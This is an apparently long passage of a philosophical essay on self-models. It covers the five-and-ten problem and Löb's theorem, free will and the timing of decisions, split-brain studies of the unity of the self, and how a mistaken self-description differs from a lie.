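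The difficulty comes from the word "if". In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent is in fact going to take the five, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", and suppose that the agent is built to take the five when it finds a proof of P. It can then reason as follows:

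1. If there is a proof of P, I will find it and take the five.
2. I will then get 5, and the part of P about the ten will be true because I don't take the ten.
3. So if there is a proof of P, P is true.

This concerns only what would follow if there were a proof. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that any standard system of arithmetic that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So P has a proof, which the agent finds if it has enough time. It then takes the five, and nothing it has proved is false. *Embedded Agency* calls this a "spurious proof". A similar agent that looked first for a proof in favour of the ten would take the ten for equally bad reasons.

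Making the agent less certain doesn't help much. If it is 95 per cent sure that it faces this choice, it can reason the same way on the assumption that it does. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* mentions a remedy called the chicken rule, which usually says that if an agent proves it won't take some action, it immediately takes it. As long as its proofs are reliable, the agent can never prove that it will leave the ten behind, so it can't use such a proof to show that the ten is worthless. The rule makes the agent something like the contrary lamp. A related remedy makes the agent occasionally try each action at random, but *Embedded Agency* warns that this doesn't guarantee sensible expectations. For example, a robot that goes down stairs only at random, without slowing down first, will learn that stairs make it fall over.

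Löb's theorem causes problems well beyond this puzzle. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most formal models of agents rely on, become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper proposes two replacement logics.

The five-and-ten problem is a better argument for McDermott's exemption than his own claim about incoherence. To find out what the ten is worth, the agent has to imagine taking it and set aside anything it knows about whether it will. A chess player does this when she works out what would happen if she gave up her queen, even though she doesn't intend to. But she only has to ignore the causes of her choice for a moment, not believe that it has none.

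### Unsolved or unsettled

A self-model might include two claims about a choice. The first is that I can't settle it by predicting it before I decide, and the second is that nothing settles it before I decide.

McDermott's phrase "still being solved for" suggests that the agent doesn't yet know what it will choose. This is compatible with the choice already being determined, just as you may not know x in 3x + 2 = 14 until you solve the equation, though the equation already fixes it at 4. His phrase "exempt from causal laws" suggests that the choice is undetermined. He moves from the first claim to the second when he writes that any system which models its own behaviour, uses the model to choose, and has beliefs about its decisions will believe that those decisions are undetermined. Yet he later says that a robot may believe that everything it does is caused and still need reasons for its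 choices. If that is possible, the exemption is a rule for running the model, and the robot doesn't have to believe that it is actually exempt.

The first claim is literally true of the robot while it is still looking for a plan. It is also true of people when they can predict their own choice only by weighing the reasons for it, because by the time they finish, they have chosen. It is less clearly true in Lloyd's lunch example.

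The second claim is false of the robot, because its program and the lit fuse settle that it will leave. List's argument about levels would make a version of the claim true of people, but only if "nothing" isn't meant to include the molecules. If some events in the brain are random, even the molecules may not settle what a person does. Fink and Lloyd reply that randomness wouldn't give the person any more control. Fink thinks a brain with a random-number generator would be a model of diminished responsibility.

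Even in a random world, a self-model that included the second claim would be right only by luck. McDermott's robot marks itself as exempt because it is a planner, and it would do so whether or not physics was deterministic, so its marker is like the faulty computer's "file deleted" message.

The essay *The Ultimate Source* suggests how people might slide from the first claim to the second. When you focus on one part of yourself, such as a craving for soup, you seem able to override it, so it doesn't seem to determine your choice. The same happens with your thrift, your habits and your wish to impress your companion, and you may conclude that nothing in you determines your choice. But these parts might determine it together, just as your neurons together can control your arm although no single neuron can.

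### What people say about their choices

Psychologists and philosophers have tried to find out which of the two claims people make. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) described two universes to students. In Universe A, everything is completely caused by what happened before it, including John's decision to have French fries. In Universe B, the same is true of everything except human decisions, so Mary's decision to have fries didn't have to happen. Over 90 per cent of the students said that our universe was more like B, so they seem to be making the second claim. Lloyd cites this study, along with another, as evidence that most people think the world is mechanistic or even deterministic, but its main result suggests the opposite.

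Nichols and Knobe asked students whether anyone in Universe A, which is deterministic, could be fully morally responsible, and 86 per cent said no. They asked other students about Bill, a man in Universe A who kills his wife and three children to be with his secretary, and 72 per cent said he was fully responsible. So people's views of what follows from determinism depend a good deal on the question they are asked.

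Eddy Nahmias and colleagues (2005), in *Surveying Freedom*, got similar answers with a different story. A supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world predicts, before Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank at a particular time, and he does. Of the participants, 76 per cent said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and 67 per cent said he could have chosen not to. When Jeremy saved a child instead, only 38 per cent said he could have chosen otherwise. This difference suggests that people's answers partly reflect whom they want to blame.

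These studies were about other people, but a self-model is about oneself. In an earlier study, Nahmias and colleagues asked participants to think of a hard choice they had made and say what they meant by "I could have chosen otherwise". Sixty-two per cent picked the answer that they could have done so only if something had been different, such as the considerations that came to mind, while 35 per cent said they could have done so even if everything had been exactly the same. On these figures, most people make no claim that conflicts with determinism, though a large minority do.

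In *Phenomenal Abilities* (2013), Oisín Deery, Matt Bedke and Shaun Nichols got the opposite result. They explained determinism to participants and asked whether the experience of being able to choose either option was compatible with it. Participants tended to say no, whether the choice was real or imagined, moral or trivial, and considered at the time or in retrospect. The one exception was not knowing which option they would choose, which they thought was compatible with determinism.

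That exception counts against the view that the sense of freedom is just ignorance of the outcome. Participants distinguished the two, and only the sense of being able to do otherwise seemed to them to conflict with determinism. But the study doesn't quite show that the conflict is in the experience, because participants had to compare an experience with a theory they had just learned. Someone whose experience leaves out the causes of her choice might easily report that the choice has no causes, as people might deny what Graziano's attention schema leaves out. Nahmias has also argued that many people misunderstand determinism as meaning that their thoughts make no difference to what they do, which would conflict with the experience of choosing.

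The most likely interpretation is that everyone's self-model treats a choice as open while they are making it, and that many people, perhaps most, add a claim about causes when asked to explain the openness. This addition varies with the wording of the question, which would be surprising if people were simply reporting their experience.

### The timing of decisions

A self-model can also be wrong about when a decision happens. In a 1983 experiment by Benjamin Libet and colleagues, participants flexed a hand whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average, the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. But electrodes on the scalp showed a slow build-up of electrical activity, called the readiness potential, that began about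 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Libet concluded that the brain initiates an action before the person is aware of deciding to act, though he thought there was still time to consciously veto it.

If he was right, people's self-models date their decisions about a third of a second too late. This would be an inaccuracy, but it wouldn't show that choices are more determined than anyone thought. Even if McDermott's robot had a perfect record of when it made each decision, its decisions would still have earlier causes.

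The reported times are doubtful. William Banks and Eve Isham (2009) played a beep shortly after participants pressed a button, and the later the beep, the later the participants said they had decided. The beep came after the decision, so they must have inferred its time partly from what happened next.

Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene (2012) questioned the other half of the result, the readiness potential. In their model, the instruction to move at some point gives the brain a weak, steady push towards moving. The push alone doesn't reach the threshold for movement, but brain activity also fluctuates at random, and the hand moves when a fluctuation carries the activity over the threshold. Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. This procedure would produce a gradual rise even if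 the person had not yet decided to move when the rise began. Similarly, if you average a share's prices over the weeks before each record high, you will find a steady climb, even if the price moves at random and nobody could have predicted the record.

Schurger and colleagues tested the model by sometimes interrupting participants with a click, which was the signal to press a button at once. The clicks came at random, so participants could not prepare for them. The model predicts that people will respond fastest when their brain activity already happens to be near the threshold, and the fastest responses did follow a slow build-up like the readiness potential.

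On this account, the commitment to move comes late, close to the time that participants report, so their self-models are roughly right about when they decided. But they may be wrong if they say "I chose that moment." When they agreed to take part, they chose to move at some moment or other, and a fluctuation determined which one.

Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) trained a computer to recognise the readiness potential and to show a red light when it detected that a participant was about to press a pedal. Participants lost points if they pressed the pedal while the light was red. They could still stop themselves if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. So the beginning of the readiness potential doesn't guarantee that the person will move. Someone who learns of a prediction early enough can make it false, as the contrary lamp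 does.

Few important choices resemble flexing a hand for no reason. Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose between charities. In some trials, the choice could determine which charity received $1,000. In others, each charity would get $500 whatever the participant chose. The usual readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference, but was absent or much weaker before those that did. If this result holds up, we can learn little from Libet's finding about decisions that people make for reasons, like the robot's decision to leave the room.

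More recent work supports Schurger's idea that the build-up comes from fluctuations. Jake Gavenas and colleagues (2024) built a network of simulated neurons whose spontaneous activity rose slowly for about two seconds before crossing a threshold. The network also predicted that neurons whose activity rises together would have related firing patterns before the rise, and recordings from single neurons in people's brains confirmed this. These results don't rule out that some of the readiness potential is real preparation for movement.

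### Free will and the belief in it

McDermott identifies free will with the belief that one is exempt from causal laws. This lets him escape the charge that he confuses free will with a belief in free will, because the belief he means is a different one. But he also thinks decisions have causes, so he seems to be saying that people are free because they are mistaken. He partly accepts this, writing that we are certain of something that "makes no sense" and that the task is to explain our certainty, not to show how it might be true.

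He could give a better answer by relying on another part of his definition, which requires the system to base its decisions on the model. A toddler in the back of a car with a toy steering wheel may be sure that he is driving, but the car would take the same route if he turned the wheel the other way. The robot's model does affect where the robot goes. If the model had shown a locked door and a sturdy metal cabinet, the robot would have rolled behind the cabinet. Believing that his choices were uncaused could not give the toddler that kind of control, and the robot would keep it even if it learned that all its decisions were caused.

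This would also improve McDermott's treatment of addiction. His alcoholic has stopped believing that deciding makes a difference. Another alcoholic might be sure every morning that he is free to refuse a drink, go through excellent reasons for refusing, and drink anyway. Neither man's deliberation controls his drinking, yet if freedom depended on this belief, the second man would be free and the first would not. One could test for control without asking either man what he believes, by watching whether his drinking changes when his reasons do.

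## Unity: modelling many processes as one agent

An alcoholic who drinks against his better judgment may say that part of him wanted to stop, but he will still say "I had a drink". People attribute their actions to a single agent even when they notice an inner conflict, and McDermott thinks a planner has good practical reasons to model itself this way.

A body can do only one thing at a time, or at least has to coordinate what it does. In McDermott's example, the part of the brain that controls needlework may have almost nothing in common with the part that controls tap dancing, but someone who plans to do both has to do one before the other. Her plan needs a single sequence of actions for a single body. She also has reason to model herself as one agent when she talks to other people, because a friend who asks where she will be at six wants one answer about the whole person.

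These reasons apply to any planner with one body, however many separate processes run inside it. So the fact that people model themselves as single agents is weak evidence that they are.

### The rigid spacecraft

McDermott's spacecraft models itself as a rigid cylinder, and this simple self-model can make accurate predictions even when it is not literally true. Suppose the craft weighs 1,000 kilograms, including a 100-kilogram crate floating loose inside, and its thruster gives a short push that would bring 1,000 kilograms to 1 metre per second. At first the push moves only the other 900 kilograms, which reach 1.11 metres per second. Then the back wall hits the crate. Once the crate stops bouncing around, everything drifts at 1 metre per second. The cylinder model predicts this speed correctly, even though it wrongly treats the crate as fixed, because the final speed depends only on the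 push and the total mass.

It is less reliable about spin. Explorer 1, the first American satellite, was long and thin, and its engineers set it spinning about its long axis. Its flexible antennas used up energy as they bent, and the satellite was soon tumbling end over end. A perfectly rigid body could have kept spinning about its long axis.

The cylinder model has only one part, so the spacecraft can't use it to find out which component has failed. If a fuel pump seizes, the spacecraft may detect that it is moving more slowly than it predicted, but to locate the fault it would need a list of its components and how they connect. Similarly, a person's report that "I can't concentrate today" may be accurate enough for cancelling a meeting, but a neurologist would need a model with more parts.

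### Three things "I am one" can mean

Someone who says "I am one" may mean that one controller directs her body. This would be true if a computational process settled conflicts between possible actions before commands reached the muscles. The process needn't be in one place, as long as the body doesn't receive incompatible commands.

She may instead mean that everything she is aware of now belongs to one stream of experience. People disagree about what property would support this. One candidate is that the system can combine any piece of information she is aware of with any other. Giulio Tononi built a theory on a related idea in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, where Φ stands for how much information a system integrates. In a simplified model of two connected hemispheres, cutting the connections replaces one highly integrated system with two smaller ones. Both still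 belong to a larger system with shared input from below the cortex, but that larger system has a much lower Φ.

Or she may mean that the person who wakes up tomorrow will be her. This claim could rest on the memories and plans that connect earlier states to later ones. Learning alone isn't enough to make such a claim. McDermott mentions TD-Gammon, a program that improved at backgammon by playing but doesn't remember any of its games, so it can't represent itself as the player who lost a particular game. People can, because they have episodic memory, or memory for particular events. If the claim is only that memories and plans link earlier states to later ones, it is often literally true, although Frith and Metzinger call sameness over time a fiction.

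A system can have some of these kinds of unity without the others. A company may have a single board that makes its decisions and records that go back a century, but few people would conclude from this that it has a stream of experience.

### Two tasks at once

Psychologists have tested the claim about control by asking people to choose two actions in quick succession. In a typical experiment, a participant hears a high or low tone and then sees a letter. They have to say which tone it was and press the key that goes with the letter. The two tasks hardly interfere if the letter comes a second after the tone, but if it comes almost at once, the key press is often delayed by a few hundred milliseconds.

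The psychologist Harold Pashler reviewed such experiments in 1994 and favoured the explanation that people can perceive two signals at once but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose that in each task, perceiving the signal takes 100 milliseconds, choosing a response takes 200 and carrying it out takes 100. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the participant has perceived it at 150 milliseconds but is still choosing what to say about the tone until 300, so the key press will be 150 milliseconds late. Bringing the letter 10 milliseconds closer to the tone should delay the key press by another 10, and results often come close to this pattern.

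This looks like a process that makes actions queue, which is some evidence for a single controller. But Eric Schumacher and colleagues (2001) found that the delay almost disappeared in some people after several practice sessions, so the queue may be partly a cautious way of handling unfamiliar tasks. We can infer little about the stream of experience from the delay, since the participant may be aware of the letter during it.

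### Cutting the corpus callosum

The most famous evidence about unity comes from people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives information mainly from the opposite half of the visual field and controls mainly the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech.

*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers on both sides of the dispute, describes a patient called Joe. When an experimenter flashed the word "Texas" in the left half of his visual field, his left hand drew a cowboy hat, and he couldn't say why. In another test, the experimenters flashed a digit in the same place. Joe guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him, until he said the right number. This looks like two agents, one of whom knows the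 answer and helps the other find it, but de Haan and colleagues point out that a single agent might know the number and need the hand's help to put it into words.

Outside the laboratory, any division is hard to see. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) note that many of these patients hold jobs, and quote an earlier description of them as fluent in conversation and able to remember events from before surgery. The patients also say they feel unchanged. This supports the claim to be one self over time, at least as far as that claim rests on memory. It can't show that the patients have only one stream of experience, because if the operation had produced two, both might include memories of the same childhood.

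### One perceiver or two?

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the textbook account in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. Neither could compare a shape on the left with one on the right. But both could report that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and could locate and identify it well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud, even when they were highly confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. De Haan and colleagues compare this possibility to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync.

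Critics answered that information could have reached the other hemisphere in more ordinary ways. In *Unifying control over the body*, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) suggest that it may have crossed through structures below the cortex, or that one hemisphere may have controlled both hands for simple pointing. They also suggest cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere makes a small movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, that the other can detect. A patient called LB could name digits from 2 to 9 flashed on his left, but took longer for larger digits. He admitted he had counted silently until a number stood out.

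Volz and colleagues think that the right hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness. They cite an experiment in which patients remembered two sequences of patterns at once, one on each side, which people with intact brains couldn't do. In another, patients found a target about twice as fast when the experimenters divided the display between the two sides, but ordinary people showed no such advantage. These results are good evidence that the hemispheres can work in parallel, but weaker evidence for two streams of experience because, as de Haan and colleagues point out, many unconscious processes run in parallel in a healthy brain too.

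If cross-cueing through small facial movements lets the hemispheres agree on what the body does, the patient still has a process that settles conflicts, even though part of it runs outside the brain. That is enough for one controller, but it gives no obvious reason to believe in one stream, since two people can also coordinate by signals. Downey disagrees about the stream, arguing that passing information through the body or the environment can be part of what unifies a patient's conscious perception.

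### The patient who thought the hard task was easier

Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, tested how DDC, one of the original two patients, judged his own performance. Two shapes appeared for 0.12 seconds, and he said whether they were the same and how sure he was. When both shapes were on one side, he did better than chance, and was more often right when he felt sure. When they were on opposite sides, he did no better than chance, yet he was highly confident on 52 per cent of trials, compared with 21 per cent when the shapes were on the same side. He also said the task was much easier with a shape on each side.

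People with intact brains find it easier too, because the shapes are then closer to the centre of their vision. DDC seems to have predicted his performance as if the two halves of his visual field still worked together. Pinto and colleagues say the operation may have damaged his insight into his own abilities, but think it more likely that he consciously experiences one complete visual field and doesn't know that the automatic comparison across it has broken down. On either explanation, he can't use his self-model to identify what has stopped working inside him, just as the rigid model of the spacecraft can't be used to identify internal faults.

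In a second experiment, DDC saw a square or a circle, and later a sign telling him whether to report that shape or choose an "X". He could combine the two pieces of information even when they appeared on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues take this as evidence of a slow, deliberate route between the hemispheres. But the result doesn't rule out cross-cueing, because even if cues can carry only about one bit (the answer to a single yes-or-no question), as they argue, one bit is enough to distinguish a square from a circle.

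### One centimetre of fibres

The newest results come from *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025), which compared four patients in Germany. Surgeons had cut the corpus callosum completely in three of them, while the fourth, a man referred to as BT, still had about a centimetre of it at the back. In one test, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the same place on either the same hand or the opposite one.

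| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the opposite hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

BT showed no sign of division in any test, although Bekir and colleagues had expected the remaining fibres to carry only visual information. In a related brain-imaging study, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients whose corpus callosum was partly cut, but was much less coordinated after a complete cut. Division apparently depends on whether information can pass between the hemispheres, and a small number of remaining fibres may be enough to carry it.

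Bekir and colleagues also say they found no evidence of the unified control that Pinto's group reported. But they ran few trials, and some of the differences they rely on are small. BT named four of five objects placed in his left hand, which they count as normal, while NR named three of five, which they count as a failure. They also tested the patients whose corpus callosum was fully severed between 6 and 34 months after surgery, whereas Pinto's patients had many years to adapt, so both groups may be right about the people they tested.

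These experiments test control and information sharing more directly than experience. De Haan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the evidence couldn't show whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two. They suggest asking a patient to choose one of four options by imagining something specific to that option, then using a scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If two independent agents were choosing at random, they would agree about a quarter of the time. De Haan and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that the two streams of experience are partly joined, so that the agents share some experiences but not others.

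### When action and report come apart

People with intact brains can also behave in ways that don't match what they would say about themselves. McDermott once found the bathroom on the fifth floor closed for cleaning and went to the one below. He was surprised that a sign was missing from the wall, and on leaving he set off for his office as if he were still on the fifth floor. He would have answered correctly if anyone had asked where he was, but the processes that would have produced that answer weren't the ones guiding his steps. McDermott adds that the processes guiding his steps that day presumably also guide him when he really is on the fifth floor, but then his self-model represents him as having decided where to go.

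After a split-brain operation, the gap can be much wider. Michael Miller, one of the researchers who tested the German patients, told UC Santa Barbara that a patient holding a comb in the left hand will use it correctly if told to use whatever is there. When experimenters put an object in TJ's left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing, though she could point with her left thumb to where someone had touched that hand. When her right hand couldn't arrange coloured blocks into patterns, she blamed her eyesight, but her left hand then made most of the patterns easily. Gazzaniga attributes such explanations to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere.

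Occasionally, a patient reaches for one piece of clothing with one hand while the other hand takes a different one. According to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, these patients complain of a disobedient limb but don't report a second personality inside them. One would expect this from a self-model that can represent only one agent, because it can represent the hand as faulty but not as being used by someone else.

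All these cases count against a strong version of the claim about control, on which whatever produces a person's reports also directs everything she does, but they don't rule out a weaker version. McDermott's walking and speech were never aimed at getting him to different floors, whereas the movements of the patient's two hands did have different aims.

### A centre of gravity

Dennett's comparison of the self to a centre of gravity explains how the idea of one "I" can be useful even if no single thing inside directs the rest. A hoop's centre of gravity is in the empty space in the middle, yet it helps predict how the hoop will roll. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), Dennett proposed that a self is a similar abstraction, around which people organise the story of a life. If a colleague promised on Monday to finish a report, I can predict that he will be at his desk on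 Thursday without knowing which parts of his brain led him to make the promise or will lead him to keep it.

The same is true of the spacecraft. While the crate was still loose, the hull moved at 1.11 metres per second and the crate was stationary, but the craft's centre of gravity was already moving at 1 metre per second. The model gave the correct speed for the craft as a whole, even though neither the hull nor the crate was moving at that speed.

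Any collection of objects has a centre of gravity, even a teapot and the Moon, but it is useful only if the parts stay together well enough for it to help predict how they move. The same must be true of selves. One can always write a single story about whatever a body does, so the story alone can't show that the body has one controller. In ordinary life, split-brain patients behave consistently enough for their families to keep using one name and one set of plans for each of them. But a model with two parts predicts better during the two seconds in which the hand of Joe, a split-brain patient, draws a hat that he can't explain.

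Physicists can also calculate exactly where a centre of gravity is, while two equally good stories about Ella's wishes may contradict each other. We can learn nothing from Dennett's comparison about whether her experiences are unified unless we already agree with him that there is nothing to explain beyond what she does and says.

### Unified whatever the model says

The philosopher Tim Bayne would reply that unity doesn't come from the self-model. In *The Unity of Consciousness* (2010), he argues that a person's experiences at any one time are all parts of a single overall experience. When I hear a piano while looking at a page, I experience the sound and the page together. I don't infer that two separate experiences have the same owner. If this is right, the second claim could be true even of someone whose self-model represented him as many agents.

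Bayne applies this to split-brain patients too. He suggests that consciousness switches quickly between the hemispheres, so there is only ever one stream, while processing in the other hemisphere is unconscious. He can also accept that DDC cannot compare two shapes, because he and Chalmers distinguish having two experiences together from being able to use their contents together.

Things would seem the same to a person whose brain contained two streams. When two people attend a concert, neither notices that the other's experience is missing. Similarly, neither stream would include the gap between them, and the one connected to speech would sincerely report that everything was unified. DDC's confidence shows how complete a visual field can seem to someone who can't compare its two halves. McDermott goes further and says that without a theory of consciousness, we can't rule out inaccessible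 selves in every ordinary person, though he finds the idea preposterous. So introspection may reveal the unity of whatever is introspecting, but it can't show how many streams a brain contains.

This reply doesn't prove Bayne wrong, and it leaves McDermott with his own problem of counting streams. If sensations exist only in self-models, the number of streams in a split brain should depend on how many self-models it has. De Haan and colleagues report that both hemispheres can recognise the patient's own face in a photograph. It would be rash to infer two subjects from this possible sign of two self-models, because recognising one's own face requires so little of a self-model.

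### Robots that split and rejoin

McDermott imagines teams of robots that sometimes act as a unit and sometimes as separate individuals. He says their self-models might be very different from ours, but don't have to be. In principle, such a team could model itself as one creature with disconnected pieces.

How accurate it is to model several processes as one agent depends on what they have to do. Suppose a robot divides into three units to search a hospital, and they lose radio contact for an hour. A self-model built for one body would imply that a robot on the roof can't also be in the kitchen. That is now false, and a plan based on it would waste two of the units. The model also has to record what each unit knows. If one finds a locked door, the robot doesn't yet know about it in any sense that would help the other two.

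When the units rejoin, the robot will remember being on the roof at noon and also being in the kitchen at noon. It should keep both memories, labelled with the unit that recorded them, although a person would normally reject one as a mistake. It should also remember any promise that one unit made to a nurse while the others were out of contact. It could truthfully say "I searched the hospital", and it could truthfully claim to be one controller while its units were in contact and settled their conflicts before acting. But it would have to count itself as three when working out how many places it needed in a lifeboat.

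## How an untrue self-model differs from a lie

A robot that split into three and still counted itself as one would be wrong about itself, but few people would call it a liar. According to the most widely accepted definition of lying, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), you lie if you tell another person something you believe to be false and intend them to believe it.

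This definition doesn't require the statement to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. By coincidence the comrade is there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true. Conversely, a minister who says that the enemy has terrible weapons isn't lying if he believes it, even if the weapons don't exist.

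Someone who describes herself lies only if she doesn't believe the description, whether or not it is literally true. People who say that their choices are uncaused, or that red has a simple felt quality, nearly always believe it, so they could be wrong about both without lying.

Some philosophers deny that a liar has to intend to deceive. Suppose a dean punishes only students who confess. A student who cheated tells him "I didn't cheat", knowing that the dean won't believe it and not caring. This looks like a lie, though the student isn't trying to fool anyone. Thomas Carson explains it by saying that a liar guarantees the truth of something he doesn't believe. Others say that lying is asserting what you believe to be false. Don Fallis's *Lying and Deception* (2010) mentions that defenders of the standard definition, which requires an intent to deceive, could reply that it still captures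 the kind of lie philosophers mainly care about. The dispute makes little difference to self-models, because both sides agree that someone who believes what she says isn't lying.

### A species that could not lie

McDermott imagines creatures on another planet whose speech is disconnected from their awareness. One of them sees some buffalo and goes to stand near a friend. After a while the friend realises that there are buffalo about and decides what to do. The two have been talking, in a language as rich as ours, but they think their noises have only social or sexual significance. Their scientists might eventually decipher the noises, but that would not make the creatures aware of their own conversations, just as neuroscience doesn't make us aware of our neurons' signals.

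McDermott says that these creatures couldn't tell lies. A female who wants to keep an attractive male to herself can mislead a rival by walking in the wrong direction, but she can't tell the rival that he is somewhere else, because she doesn't control what she says. Natural selection might have shaped the speech system so that it never reveals where attractive males are. If the male were in mortal danger and the female ran to her rival for help, the rival wouldn't learn where he was and might even come away with a false location. The female wouldn't be lying, because she would want her rival to know the truth.

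The creatures' language might contain words for "I" and "you", which McDermott sees as a complication. If someone asked the female why she had given the wrong place, the answer might be "I thought he was there; I must have been mistaken." A visitor from Earth who had learned the language would notice nothing odd. McDermott suggests that it may be better to say that each creature has two selves, one connected to language and one not.

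In that case, the talking self might be lying after all. Suppose it tells the female's sisters where the male really is, tells her rivals he is somewhere else, and plans its later remarks around his true location. We would naturally say that it knows where he is and means to mislead the rivals. So we can't conclude that nobody is lying until we know whether whatever produces the words has its own beliefs. One way to find out is to compare what it says in different situations.

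### Other kinds of falsehood

Four questions help distinguish a lie from other falsehoods. Does the speaker believe the statement? Does anyone intend it to mislead? Would an accurate statement have served the same purpose? And would the speaker correct it if shown the facts?

A woman whose watch has stopped makes an honest error when she tells a stranger that it is noon, and she will correct it as soon as she sees a working clock. Confabulation is a false account of oneself that someone gives without knowing it is made up. A man with severe memory loss may say he went to the office this morning, although he has been in a hospital bed for a month. He too believes what he says, but he may stick to the story when a nurse contradicts him, or replace it with another. A novelist doesn't believe her story and doesn't want her readers to believe it either.

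Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) describes a speaker who doesn't care whether what he says is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. A job applicant who announces a lifelong passion for logistics may never have asked himself whether he has one. If he hides anything, it is that he is only trying to make an impression. He would have been just as willing to say something true if it had made the same impression.

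A mother who has found stolen phones in her son's room may convince herself that he is looking after them for a friend, and avoid looking in the garage. Philosophers disagree about whether such people intend to mislead themselves. A hoverfly has the yellow and black stripes of a wasp, so birds that have learned to avoid wasps leave it alone. The fly presumably has no beliefs about its stripes, but they protect it only because they mislead birds.

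| | Does the speaker believe it? | Does anyone intend to mislead? | Does it work only by being false? | Would the speaker correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | No | Usually | Usually | Not willingly |
| Honest error | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Confabulation | Yes | No | No | Often not |
| Fiction | No | No | No | Nothing to correct |
| Bullshit | Doesn't care | Yes, about his aims | No | Only if it helped him |
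| Self-deception | Yes, at least partly | Disputed | Usually | Not easily |
| Deceptive signal | No belief needed | No | Yes | Unable to |

Suppose someone asks McDermott's robot why it rolled away from the bomb, and it replies, "I chose freely." It means that nothing settled its choice beforehand, which is false.

On McDermott's account, the robot believes what it says and doesn't intend to mislead anyone. It survived because it compared staying with leaving, not because its belief was false. It could have made the same comparison with an accurate note that it hadn't yet worked out what to do. By these three tests, "I chose freely" is an honest error, like the time on the stopped watch.

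The result of the fourth test is less clear. An engineer could show the robot a record of its processing, and the robot could withdraw its remark. But the next time it stands beside a bomb, it will have to treat its choice as open again and will be inclined to describe it in the same words. The woman with the watch needs only one correction, whereas the robot is more like someone who still sees one line as longer than another after measuring them and finding them equal.

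### Knowing better and saying it anyway

McDermott's robot can't stop believing it is free, even once it knows where the belief comes from, and McDermott reports something similar about himself. He accepts his theory of free will, but it hasn't changed how he thinks about his actions. Suppose he tells a waiter, "I'll have the fish, though I could have had the lamb." By his own theory, something caused him to choose the fish, so one might wonder whether he is being honest.

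Someone whose theory contradicts his description of himself may not be lying, because he may still believe the description in a way that the theory can't change. Similarly, a woman who has lost a hand may say that it itches. She knows the hand is gone, and her doctor takes her to be reporting how things feel.

Another defence is that he is speaking as people do about the sunrise. A forecaster who says the sun will rise at 6.40 doesn't believe it travels round the Earth or want viewers to believe so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several such untruths. A servant tells a visitor "Madam is not at home", and both understand Madam doesn't want company. Two guests at a party talk about "the man drinking a martini" because the phrase is an easy way to pick him out, though both know his glass contains something else.

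Fictionalism is a more developed version of this idea. A fictionalist about some subject doesn't believe that certain things exist but thinks it is useful to talk as if they did, much as people say Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. In *Mind as Metaphor* (2023), the philosopher Adam Toon defends fictionalism about the mind. He thinks that when we talk about beliefs and desires, we treat people as if they had an inner world of representations. An illusionist could take a similar view of "my tooth hurts".

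Fictionalism seems wrong as an account of what most people are doing now. Readers know that Holmes is invented, but people who say they have a toothache aren't pretending. It is more plausible as advice to someone who has come to doubt her self-model and still has to tell a dentist about her pain. Even then, it may not work for every part of the self-model. Pretending seems to require beliefs and intentions, so a person who calls all beliefs fictional has to explain how anyone can pretend. Free choice doesn't raise this problem, because an agent can pretend that its choices are uncaused whether or not they are.

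Whether an informed speaker is lying depends on what the listener wants to know. The forecaster would be lying if she told an astronomy class that the sun goes round the Earth. A robot that has accepted the engineer's account can honestly say "I could have stayed" to a colleague who wants to know whether anyone forced it out of the room. But it would be lying if, to protect its manufacturer from a lawsuit, it told a court that nothing in its program had caused it to leave.

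### Self-deception that evolved to mislead

The Encyclopedia also mentions a definition of lying that leaves out the speaker's intentions and covers any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. By this definition the hoverfly is a liar, which is hard to accept. Still, the definition includes something the standard one misses, since a falsehood's function can be to mislead people even if nobody intends it.

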